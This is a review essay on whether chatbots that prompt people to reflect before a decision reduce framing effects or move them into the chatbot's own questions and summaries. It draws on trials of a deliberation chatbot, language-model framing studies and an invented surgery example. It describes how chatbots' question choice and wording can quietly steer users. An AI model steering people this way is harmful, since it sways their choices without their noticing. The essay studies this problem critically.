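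The people who did the written exercise also became less confident in their understanding of the policy. Earlier research partly explains this. People tend to overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that explaining step by step how a policy would work made people's views less extreme. In the new trial, 42 percent of those who did the written exercise admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22 percent of chatbot users, and it was mainly these people who rated their understanding lower. Admitting a gap did not lead to better discussion.

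### Whether the chatbot steered anyone

More chatbot users changed their rating before the discussion, but the total change by the end was about the same in all three conditions.

| Change in opinion | Chatbot | Written exercise | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between supporting, neutral and opposed before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
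| Average size of the change before the discussion | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average size of the change from first rating to last | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

Li and colleagues infer from the last row that the chatbot "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants." They suggest the chatbot brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway. This fits the results, since the video group moved 0.70 points during the discussion and the chatbot group only 0.55.

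The last row measures how far people moved, regardless of direction. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 35 move up a point and 35 move down a point, while in another group of 100, 70 move up a point. The average size of the change is 0.70 points in both groups, but only the second has shifted to one side. Two groups can therefore show the same amount of change even if one of them was strongly steered.

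The researchers also report that the direction of change did not differ between conditions, which is better evidence. Across conditions, people moved an average of 0.34 points against facial recognition and 0.33 points against the Medicaid requirement, and their average opinion on broadcasting stayed about the same. However, the paper does not give averages by condition. About 130 people considered each policy in each condition, so if individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error on a comparison between conditions would be about 0.3 points. The chatbot could then have pushed people against facial recognition by nearly as much as the entire average shift without producing a significant result.

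This comparison was also made after the discussion, which may have hidden an earlier push from the chatbot. In ten minutes people heard two others' reasons, and these may have replaced whatever the chatbot had brought to mind. Steering should be easiest to see just before the discussion, but for that stage Li and colleagues report how much people changed and not in which direction. That stage matters most in practice, because people who consult a chatbot at home usually don't have a group discussion afterward.

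Steering could also depend on the user. A chatbot that knows each person's rating and mentions an opposing consideration might lower supporters' ratings and raise opponents' ratings, and these shifts would cancel out in the average. The trial's results are evidence against this, because such steering would have brought opinions closer to the midpoint. Before the discussion, chatbot users' opinions were 0.06 points (±0.13) further from it than the video group's.

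Opinions within the groups also converged, and the gap between the two most distant members shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after the written exercise and 0.37 after the video. The researchers suggest that the chatbot prepared people to reach deeper agreement. But all three members of a group had talked to the same chatbot, so they may have converged because it had raised similar considerations with each of them. Testing groups in which only one member had used it would help separate these explanations. Li and colleagues recommend such mixed groups for a different reason, to learn whether one person's reflection improves the whole discussion.

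Most users rated the chatbot as neutral. This is weak evidence that it was, since most users of the slanted writing assistant also thought its suggestions were balanced.

### What every group had read

Participants in all three conditions read the same briefing and policy statement before giving a first rating, so comparing the conditions cannot reveal the effect of any slant in those texts. Such wording could matter in the broadcasting question, which asked whether the government "should end federal funding for public broadcasters". The briefing explained that Congress had already canceled the funding in July 2025, so the researchers could equally have asked whether Congress should restore it. That wording would have made the absence of funding the status quo, and a similar switch swayed votes in LeBoeuf and Shafir's election problem.

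Li and colleagues did not vary the wording of the chatbot's questions either. Every user's chatbot had the same system prompt, so the conversations differed only because of differences between users. The trial therefore measures how this kind of reflection affects a discussion, compared with writing or no reflection. To learn whether it helps people resist framing, the researchers would have needed to describe the policies in different ways and check whether the description affected chatbot users' opinions less than other participants' opinions.

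The published conversations show why the wording of a question could matter. One participant who supported the Medicaid requirement said that "health is certainly the greatest progenitor of wealth". The chatbot asked how the fact that "health can be a prerequisite for work" fitted with the principle that people should contribute to society. The participant found the logic "somewhat circular", told the group that the policy might be unfair to people with health problems, and ended one point less favorable to it. The question was fair and built on the participant's own words, but it drew attention to a weakness in the policy. Asking whether work improves people's health would have drawn attention to a possible strength while following the same rules.

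Some opinion change came from new facts. The chatbot could not search the internet, so when users asked for information, it suggested that they look it up. Of the 53 people who received this suggestion, 22 did so, and their opinions then moved 0.76 points on average, more than in any other part of the trial. Li and colleagues link this to Goodin's claim that much opinion change happens while people gather information. The group was small, though, and the people who searched may already have been unsure.

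### Other chatbots that ask questions

The essay tutor MAIKE, described in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), follows a stricter rule than the DeepMind chatbot. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues designed it to help secondary-school students improve an argument without stating an opinion, giving an answer or writing any of the essay. The program first labels each part of the essay as strong or weak and rates the whole for logic, persuasiveness and fairness to other views. It then generates eight questions about the weaknesses and asks one. Students see the question but not the ratings.

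Favero and colleagues tested MAIKE with 65 students, some of whom used an ordinary educational chatbot with the same interface and language model. About 40 percent improved their essay scores. MAIKE's users spent more of their conversation on ideas (56 percent, compared with 44 percent), and students who carried ideas from the conversation into their revisions tended to gain more. This last result is a correlation, and better students may be more likely both to carry ideas over and to improve.

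A tutor that never states an opinion can still direct attention, because the hidden ratings determine what the student thinks about next. Good teachers do this deliberately in a classroom. Favero and colleagues cite an experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which people spotted illogical statements more accurately when an AI phrased its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. A question can therefore lead people to a conclusion at least as effectively as a statement. That helps when the conclusion is correct, as it was in that experiment, but a policy question usually has no agreed answer. Favero and colleagues also describe a system for second-language writers that drew its questions from a fixed list. Its questions cannot adapt to the writer, but anyone can inspect them for slant beforehand.

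*Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that only introduced a topic and encouraged people to say more. Forty people used it to reflect on a major decision, such as whether to buy or rent a home. Coders then measured how many kinds of consideration people covered and how fully they developed them. People rated their own reflections as broader and deeper than the coders' measures indicated, so someone reflecting with such a passive chatbot may not notice what they have missed. The chatbot's topics could also introduce framing. One was a choice between having children and "remaining child-free", a more positive phrase than "childless".

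### Chatbots that take a side before a discussion

At the other extreme, in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people used a chatbot to prepare for a discussion with another person. The chatbot always opposed their view, always supported it or presented both sides. People whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more than the others and trusted the chatbot less. Those whose chatbot agreed with them used more agreeable language in the discussion.

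Song and colleagues interpret the larger opinion changes as greater openness to revising an initial view. These changes could equally reflect persuasion, because a chatbot that only argues against someone gives them reasons on one side. Li and colleagues are more cautious about their own result, saying that opinion change after reflection could come from weighing perspectives or from undesirable steering by the AI. With about 28 people per chatbot, the smaller study also provides little evidence about how the effect varied between topics.

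People who use a chatbot to prepare for a discussion hear from someone else afterward, but in private uses such as journaling, nobody else may ever question how the AI described the matter. For this reason, Kim, Wang and colleagues study in *Reflective Agency* how AI journaling tools shape people's understanding of themselves as well as support it.

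## Whether reflection prompts protect users from the AI's own framing

A chatbot that encourages reflection also describes the choice, selects the questions and responds to the answers, and its wording can favor one option at each of these points. Reflection might therefore weaken the influence of the description a person started with but strengthen the influence of the chatbot's wording. The person is better protected overall only if the first effect is larger than the second.

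### One conversation about an operation

Suppose a patient has a heart condition that drugs can control. An operation would probably cure it, but 10 of every 100 patients die in surgery. She asks a chatbot to help her think it over.

The chatbot starts with the facts, which it can present as 90 percent of patients surviving or 10 percent dying. A similar change swayed choices in LeBoeuf and Shafir's cancer problem. The chatbot then asks a question, perhaps what she would do if she no longer needed the drugs, or how her family would manage without her. Both questions are open and neither recommends anything, but they bring different considerations to mind. One participant became less favorable toward the Medicaid requirement after the DeepMind chatbot asked about health. If the chatbot asks for reasons on both sides, it has to ask about one side first, and the order can influence her choice,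 as it did in the disease problem.

The chatbot may then offer an opposing view. If she favors the operation, it could mention the risk of death, or only the scar. Chong and Druckman found that a weak argument can push people toward the other side, so mentioning only the scar might make her more committed to the operation. When the chatbot sums up her thinking at the end, it could write that she is ready to take a chance on a cure, or that she is willing to risk her life to stop taking drugs. Either could be a fair account of her answers, but the wording could still sway her, as slanted AI summaries of product reviews swayed readers.

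People can at least compare a summary of their own thoughts with what they meant. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. The language model GPT-4o then rewrote each account in a more constructive light while trying to keep the person's style. Most people felt less negative afterward, but they found the new version less authentic and felt less ownership of it. The study had no comparison group, so the writing itself may explain some of the relief. Although participants knew that the AI had altered their words, some still saw the result as a mirror of their own feelings, and a person who sees a summary that way has little reason to check it for a slant.

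### An effect that shrinks and an effect that moves

All the numbers in this example are invented. Without reflection, 65 percent of patients accept the operation when they read survival rates and 35 percent when they read death rates, a 30-point framing effect. Other patients first answer a chatbot's reflection prompts, whose wording leans either toward the operation or away from it. The last two columns show the share who accept the operation under two possible outcomes.

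| Patients read | Prompts lean | If the effect has moved | If the effect has shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rates | Toward the operation | 65% | 57% |
| Survival rates | Away from it | 45% | 53% |
| Death rates | Toward the operation | 55% | 47% |
| Death rates | Away from it | 35% | 43% |

In both columns, reflection reduces the effect of the options' wording on choices from 30 points to 10. If the effect has moved to the prompts, their wording shifts choices by another 20 points. Patients whose options and prompts both favor the operation are then 30 points more likely to accept it than patients whose options and prompts both discourage it, so reflection has not made them any harder to sway. If the effect has shrunk, the prompts add only 4 points, for a total of 14. A researcher who gave everyone the same prompts would measure only the 10-point effect of the options, so either column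 would look like a two-thirds reduction.

The two influences reinforce each other only when they favor the same choice. If the chatbot always favored the choice opposite to the one suggested by the wording each patient had read, which is roughly the remedy that query theory suggests, 45 percent would accept the operation after reading survival rates and 55 percent after reading death rates, a small but reversed framing effect.

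A framing effect can also do more harm if it moves from the descriptions of a treatment to a chatbot's reflection prompts, even if its size stays the same. Suppose 1,000 patients are considering an operation, and half read each of two descriptions that sway them equally in opposite directions. Without reflection, 500 accept the operation. Now suppose they all use one chatbot whose prompts lean away from it. If the effect has moved at full size, 400 accept, and if it has shrunk, 480 do. Differences among many hospitals' leaflets may balance out, but a slant in a widely used chatbot sways all its users the same way.

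### How to tell the two apart

To test whether reflection prompts protect users from the AI's own framing, researchers would have to vary the wording of the options and the wording of the prompts independently, and include people who do not reflect. With two descriptions of an operation, this takes six groups. For each description, one group would answer prompts that lean toward the operation, another would answer prompts that lean away from it, and a third would spend the same time on an unrelated task. The two sets of prompts should state the same facts. For example, one could ask what a 90 percent chance of surviving means to the patient, and the other what a 10 percent chance of dying means to her. The researchers would then compare the effect of wording the options and prompts together with the effect of wording the options alone in the groups that did not reflect.

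About 300 people per group, or 1,800 in all, would usually be enough to detect a fall from 30 points to 14. Showing that the total had stayed the same to within 10 points would take about 860 per group, or more than 5,000 in all. A small study that found no significant fall would therefore not show that the effect had merely moved.

The disease experiment that set the order in which people listed their reasons varied the order and the wording independently. To learn whether listing reasons protects people, researchers would also need a group that listed none.

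In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 participants framed choices through a chatbot after either a simple or a demanding conversation. The simple conversation consisted of yes-or-no questions, for example about music, and the demanding one consisted of questions that described each of four artists by comparison with the others. People who had the demanding conversation reported more mental effort, and in some problems the wording or the default option influenced them more. The conversation was unrelated to the choice, so it resembled the memory loads in earlier experiments more than reflection. Still, a tiring set of reflection prompts might also strengthen the effect of the original wording, so a test of such prompts needs comparison groups that do not reflect.

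Researchers should also record how strongly people prefer their choice. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On a standard framing problem, Jev chose the sure option in every response under gain wording and in 97 percent under loss wording, so its choices made it look almost immune to framing. But the probability it gave the gamble was about 34 percentage points higher under loss wording. In an edited version of the problem, that probability was about 11 points lower under loss wording. A patient might likewise make the same choice under either wording but be much less sure of it under one, and so easier to sway later.

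### Advice that follows the patient's wording

In practice, a chatbot's slant may start with the wording of the user's own question rather than with deliberately slanted prompts like those in the invented example. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven language models 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering a treatment that a doctor has recommended. The question mentions either a 60 percent chance that it will lead to a good outcome or a 40 percent chance that it will not, and asks what to do. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

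The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4 percent of cases, but it went directly from yes to no, or the reverse, in only 0.6 percent. In 92 percent of the changes, the answer moved from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, or from "yes" to "uncertain". The models usually became more cautious when the question mentioned the chance of failure. People who rated a sample of the answers without knowing the question's wording found the answers to loss questions more directive, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale.

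If a chatbot's reflection prompts follow the same pattern, a patient who has read death rates and repeats them in her question will get prompts that lean away from the operation, adding to the influence of the death rates themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested single answers, not longer conversations, so they did not establish whether a chatbot's questions shift in the same way.

Following the patient's wording is sometimes reasonable. Sher and McKenzie argued that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can carry information, and a patient who mentions the chance of dying may do so because she is afraid. Advice that takes her fear into account could suit her better. But if she copied the phrase from a leaflet, the chatbot would be reinforcing the leaflet's framing instead of responding to her.

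### What stating both probabilities achieves

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on three of the models, using questions in a conversational style. One added an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. The other rewrote the question to state both probabilities.

| What the models read | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| One probability, in gain or loss wording | 34.2% |
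| The same, with an instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities in one sentence | 6.7% |
| The same question, asked repeatedly | 7.1% |

Stating both probabilities almost eliminated the difference between the gain and loss versions. This was nearly inevitable, because the rewriting made the two versions identical, so only the ordinary variation between repeated answers remained. The models did not become less susceptible to framing. Chatbot developers could still build in this rewriting step, and it would work better than telling the model to be careful.

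The step makes advice consistent but not neutral. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the combined sentence states the chance of a good outcome first, so every patient would read it in that order. It is also uncertain whether complete descriptions protect people, since Druckman's and DeKay's results conflict.

### Longer reasoning in the model

If careful thought protected language models from framing, a chatbot that reasoned before replying would be less likely to pass on a slant. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found some support for this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff and were largely insensitive to gain or loss wording. Conversational models were more sensitive to it than the 360 people who made the same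 choices. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for much of the difference between the two kinds of model. Asking models to explain themselves was less reliable, since a one-sentence explanation usually brought choices closer to the higher average payoff than a longer mathematical one did.

These gambles differ from the disease problem in two ways. One gamble was worth more on average, so a model could calculate an answer. Ge and colleagues also scored a model as consistent if it reversed its choice between the gain and loss versions, which implies that the loss version replaced winnings with actual losses. If so, the two versions described different facts, and the experiment did not test equivalence framing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models Ge and colleagues tested, changed its advice in 32.6 percent of the cases that Zhang and colleagues gave it, but in only 14.1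 percent in the smaller conversational test.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports a similar result for decisions that followed set rules. Emotional storytelling did not detectably change the decisions of two reasoning models; the average shift was −1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Reasoning may protect a model mainly on questions that a rule or calculation can settle, unlike the question of whether to risk an operation.

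In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested the idea more directly by varying how long models reasoned about management decisions. The 30 scenarios covered six biases, including framing. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Framing shifted all seven models' answers in the opposite direction from the usual human shift, so a developer who corrected for the human pattern could make the bias worse.

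Kraishan's test of longer reasoning was weaker than its maximum limit of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) suggests. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than 620. Only five scenarios concerned framing. Telling models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced a different bias, the influence of an irrelevant number, in all five scenarios that tested it, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

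Reasoning can also make the order of options affect a model's choices more. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that four small models favored options in one position on the list. When they had to explain their reasoning before choosing, this preference grew stronger in all four, and in one it switched to the other position.

### Extra information

Giving a model more facts has a mixed effect on framing effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), models chose between a safe and a risky option in four scenarios, including the disease problem. Before choosing, they could read up to four of seven cards about the costs, benefits, timing and worst case of each option. The table shows how much more often models chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording, in percentage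 points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which ended with a larger gap than it had with no cards. The researchers could be confident that the gap had fallen below 10 points in only two cases, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. None of the six models reasoned before answering, so the results do not contradict those of Ge and colleagues.

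Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. Under gain wording, the models chose the safe option at least 96 percent of the time once they had cards, so the gap could shrink only if they also became more cautious under loss wording. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from the cards pushing models toward the safe option, rather than from the models becoming less sensitive to wording. Similarly, a patient who reflects using facts supplied by a chatbot could be less influenced by the wording she first read because she is more influenced by the facts the chatbot selected.

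The study also included 198 students who chose how many cards to open. Their gap was 19 points when they opened no cards or one card, with no clear gap when they opened more. But the loss scenarios always came last, when students opened fewer cards, and covered different topics, so this does not show that the cards protected them.

### Why prompts might protect

A chatbot could protect people by showing them both descriptions, as the counter-frames in Druckman's 2004 experiment did. A similar step helps language models. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had eight models consider the opposite wording of a question about a stereotype, write guidelines for a fair answer and revise their first answer. On one test, this cut the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92 percent. Other instructions meant to reduce bias often left the difference in place.

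However, the correct answer on that test was always "unknown", because the questions deliberately left out the information needed to choose. A model could do well by becoming more cautious under both wordings. But a patient has to choose, and she may stick to whatever she preferred after the first description, as people did in the experiment by Lawson and colleagues. A chatbot should therefore show both descriptions before asking what she prefers.

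The chatbot could also offer an equally strong opposing argument that the patient would not have thought of alone. But the chatbot would be deciding which arguments count as strong. Doctors or patient groups could write the arguments in advance, and reviewers could then check them for balance.

A third way is to invite people to question the chatbot's own wording. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) showed some people a description of the AI's values before they wrote with it, and they relied on it less. But people can rely on an AI less without judging its suggestions any better, and general warnings did not protect users of the slanted writing assistant. A chatbot could instead give a patient a specific task, such as rewriting its summary from the point of view of someone who had chosen differently. The patient would then have to look for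 what the summary had left out.

### Why prompts might only move the effect

The framing effect is more likely to shift when one system writes the description, the questions, the opposing view and the summary. The user sees no other version, so nothing prompts her to notice the slant. The AI Reflector trial could not detect such a slant because every user's chatbot had the same instructions. Designers also often leave people little control over reflection. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) found that the system set the pace in 51 of 134 interactive designs, though the sample was a personal selection of notable examples and the review did not examine wording.

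Telling the chatbot to stay neutral may not be enough. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote scenarios to emphasize different values, for example by calling the same online post either unsafe for people or a contested idea open to debate. The rewrites changed the decisions of three small models in 36 to 47 percent of cases, compared with 18 to 22 percent for ordinary paraphrases. Simple instructions meant to keep the decisions stable made them less stable. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because "unsafe" and "contested" arguably make different claims, although the researchers describe the rewrites as preserving the facts. A chatbot that asks a patient about her family instead of her freedom makes the same kind of choice between values.

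A slanted question may influence patients less than a slanted description does, because people answer questions in their own words and two patients who hear the same question will think of different reasons. The effect of a reflection prompt might then be closer to 4 points than to 20. In the writing-assistant experiments, however, even people who accepted none of the suggested words moved toward the assistant's position, which gives some reason to doubt this. But that assistant supplied arguments, and a question alone could have less influence.

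Developers can also inspect a chatbot more easily than a hospital can inspect what its doctors say. They can give it the same case worded in terms of survival and in terms of death, then have people who don't know the wording rate which option each of its questions favors. This would catch slants that follow the user's wording, but not a slant that is the same under both. Patients can run a rough version of the test by asking about survival and death in separate conversations.

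Asking a second chatbot may help less than it seems to. Ge and colleagues found that leading reasoning models' choices between gambles correlated at more than 0.8 with one another, as did those of leading conversational models. If the models' framings are as similar as their choices, a second chatbot will often repeat the first one's framing. A patient who has already talked to her surgeon or written down her own reasons has a description of the choice that did not come from a chatbot.
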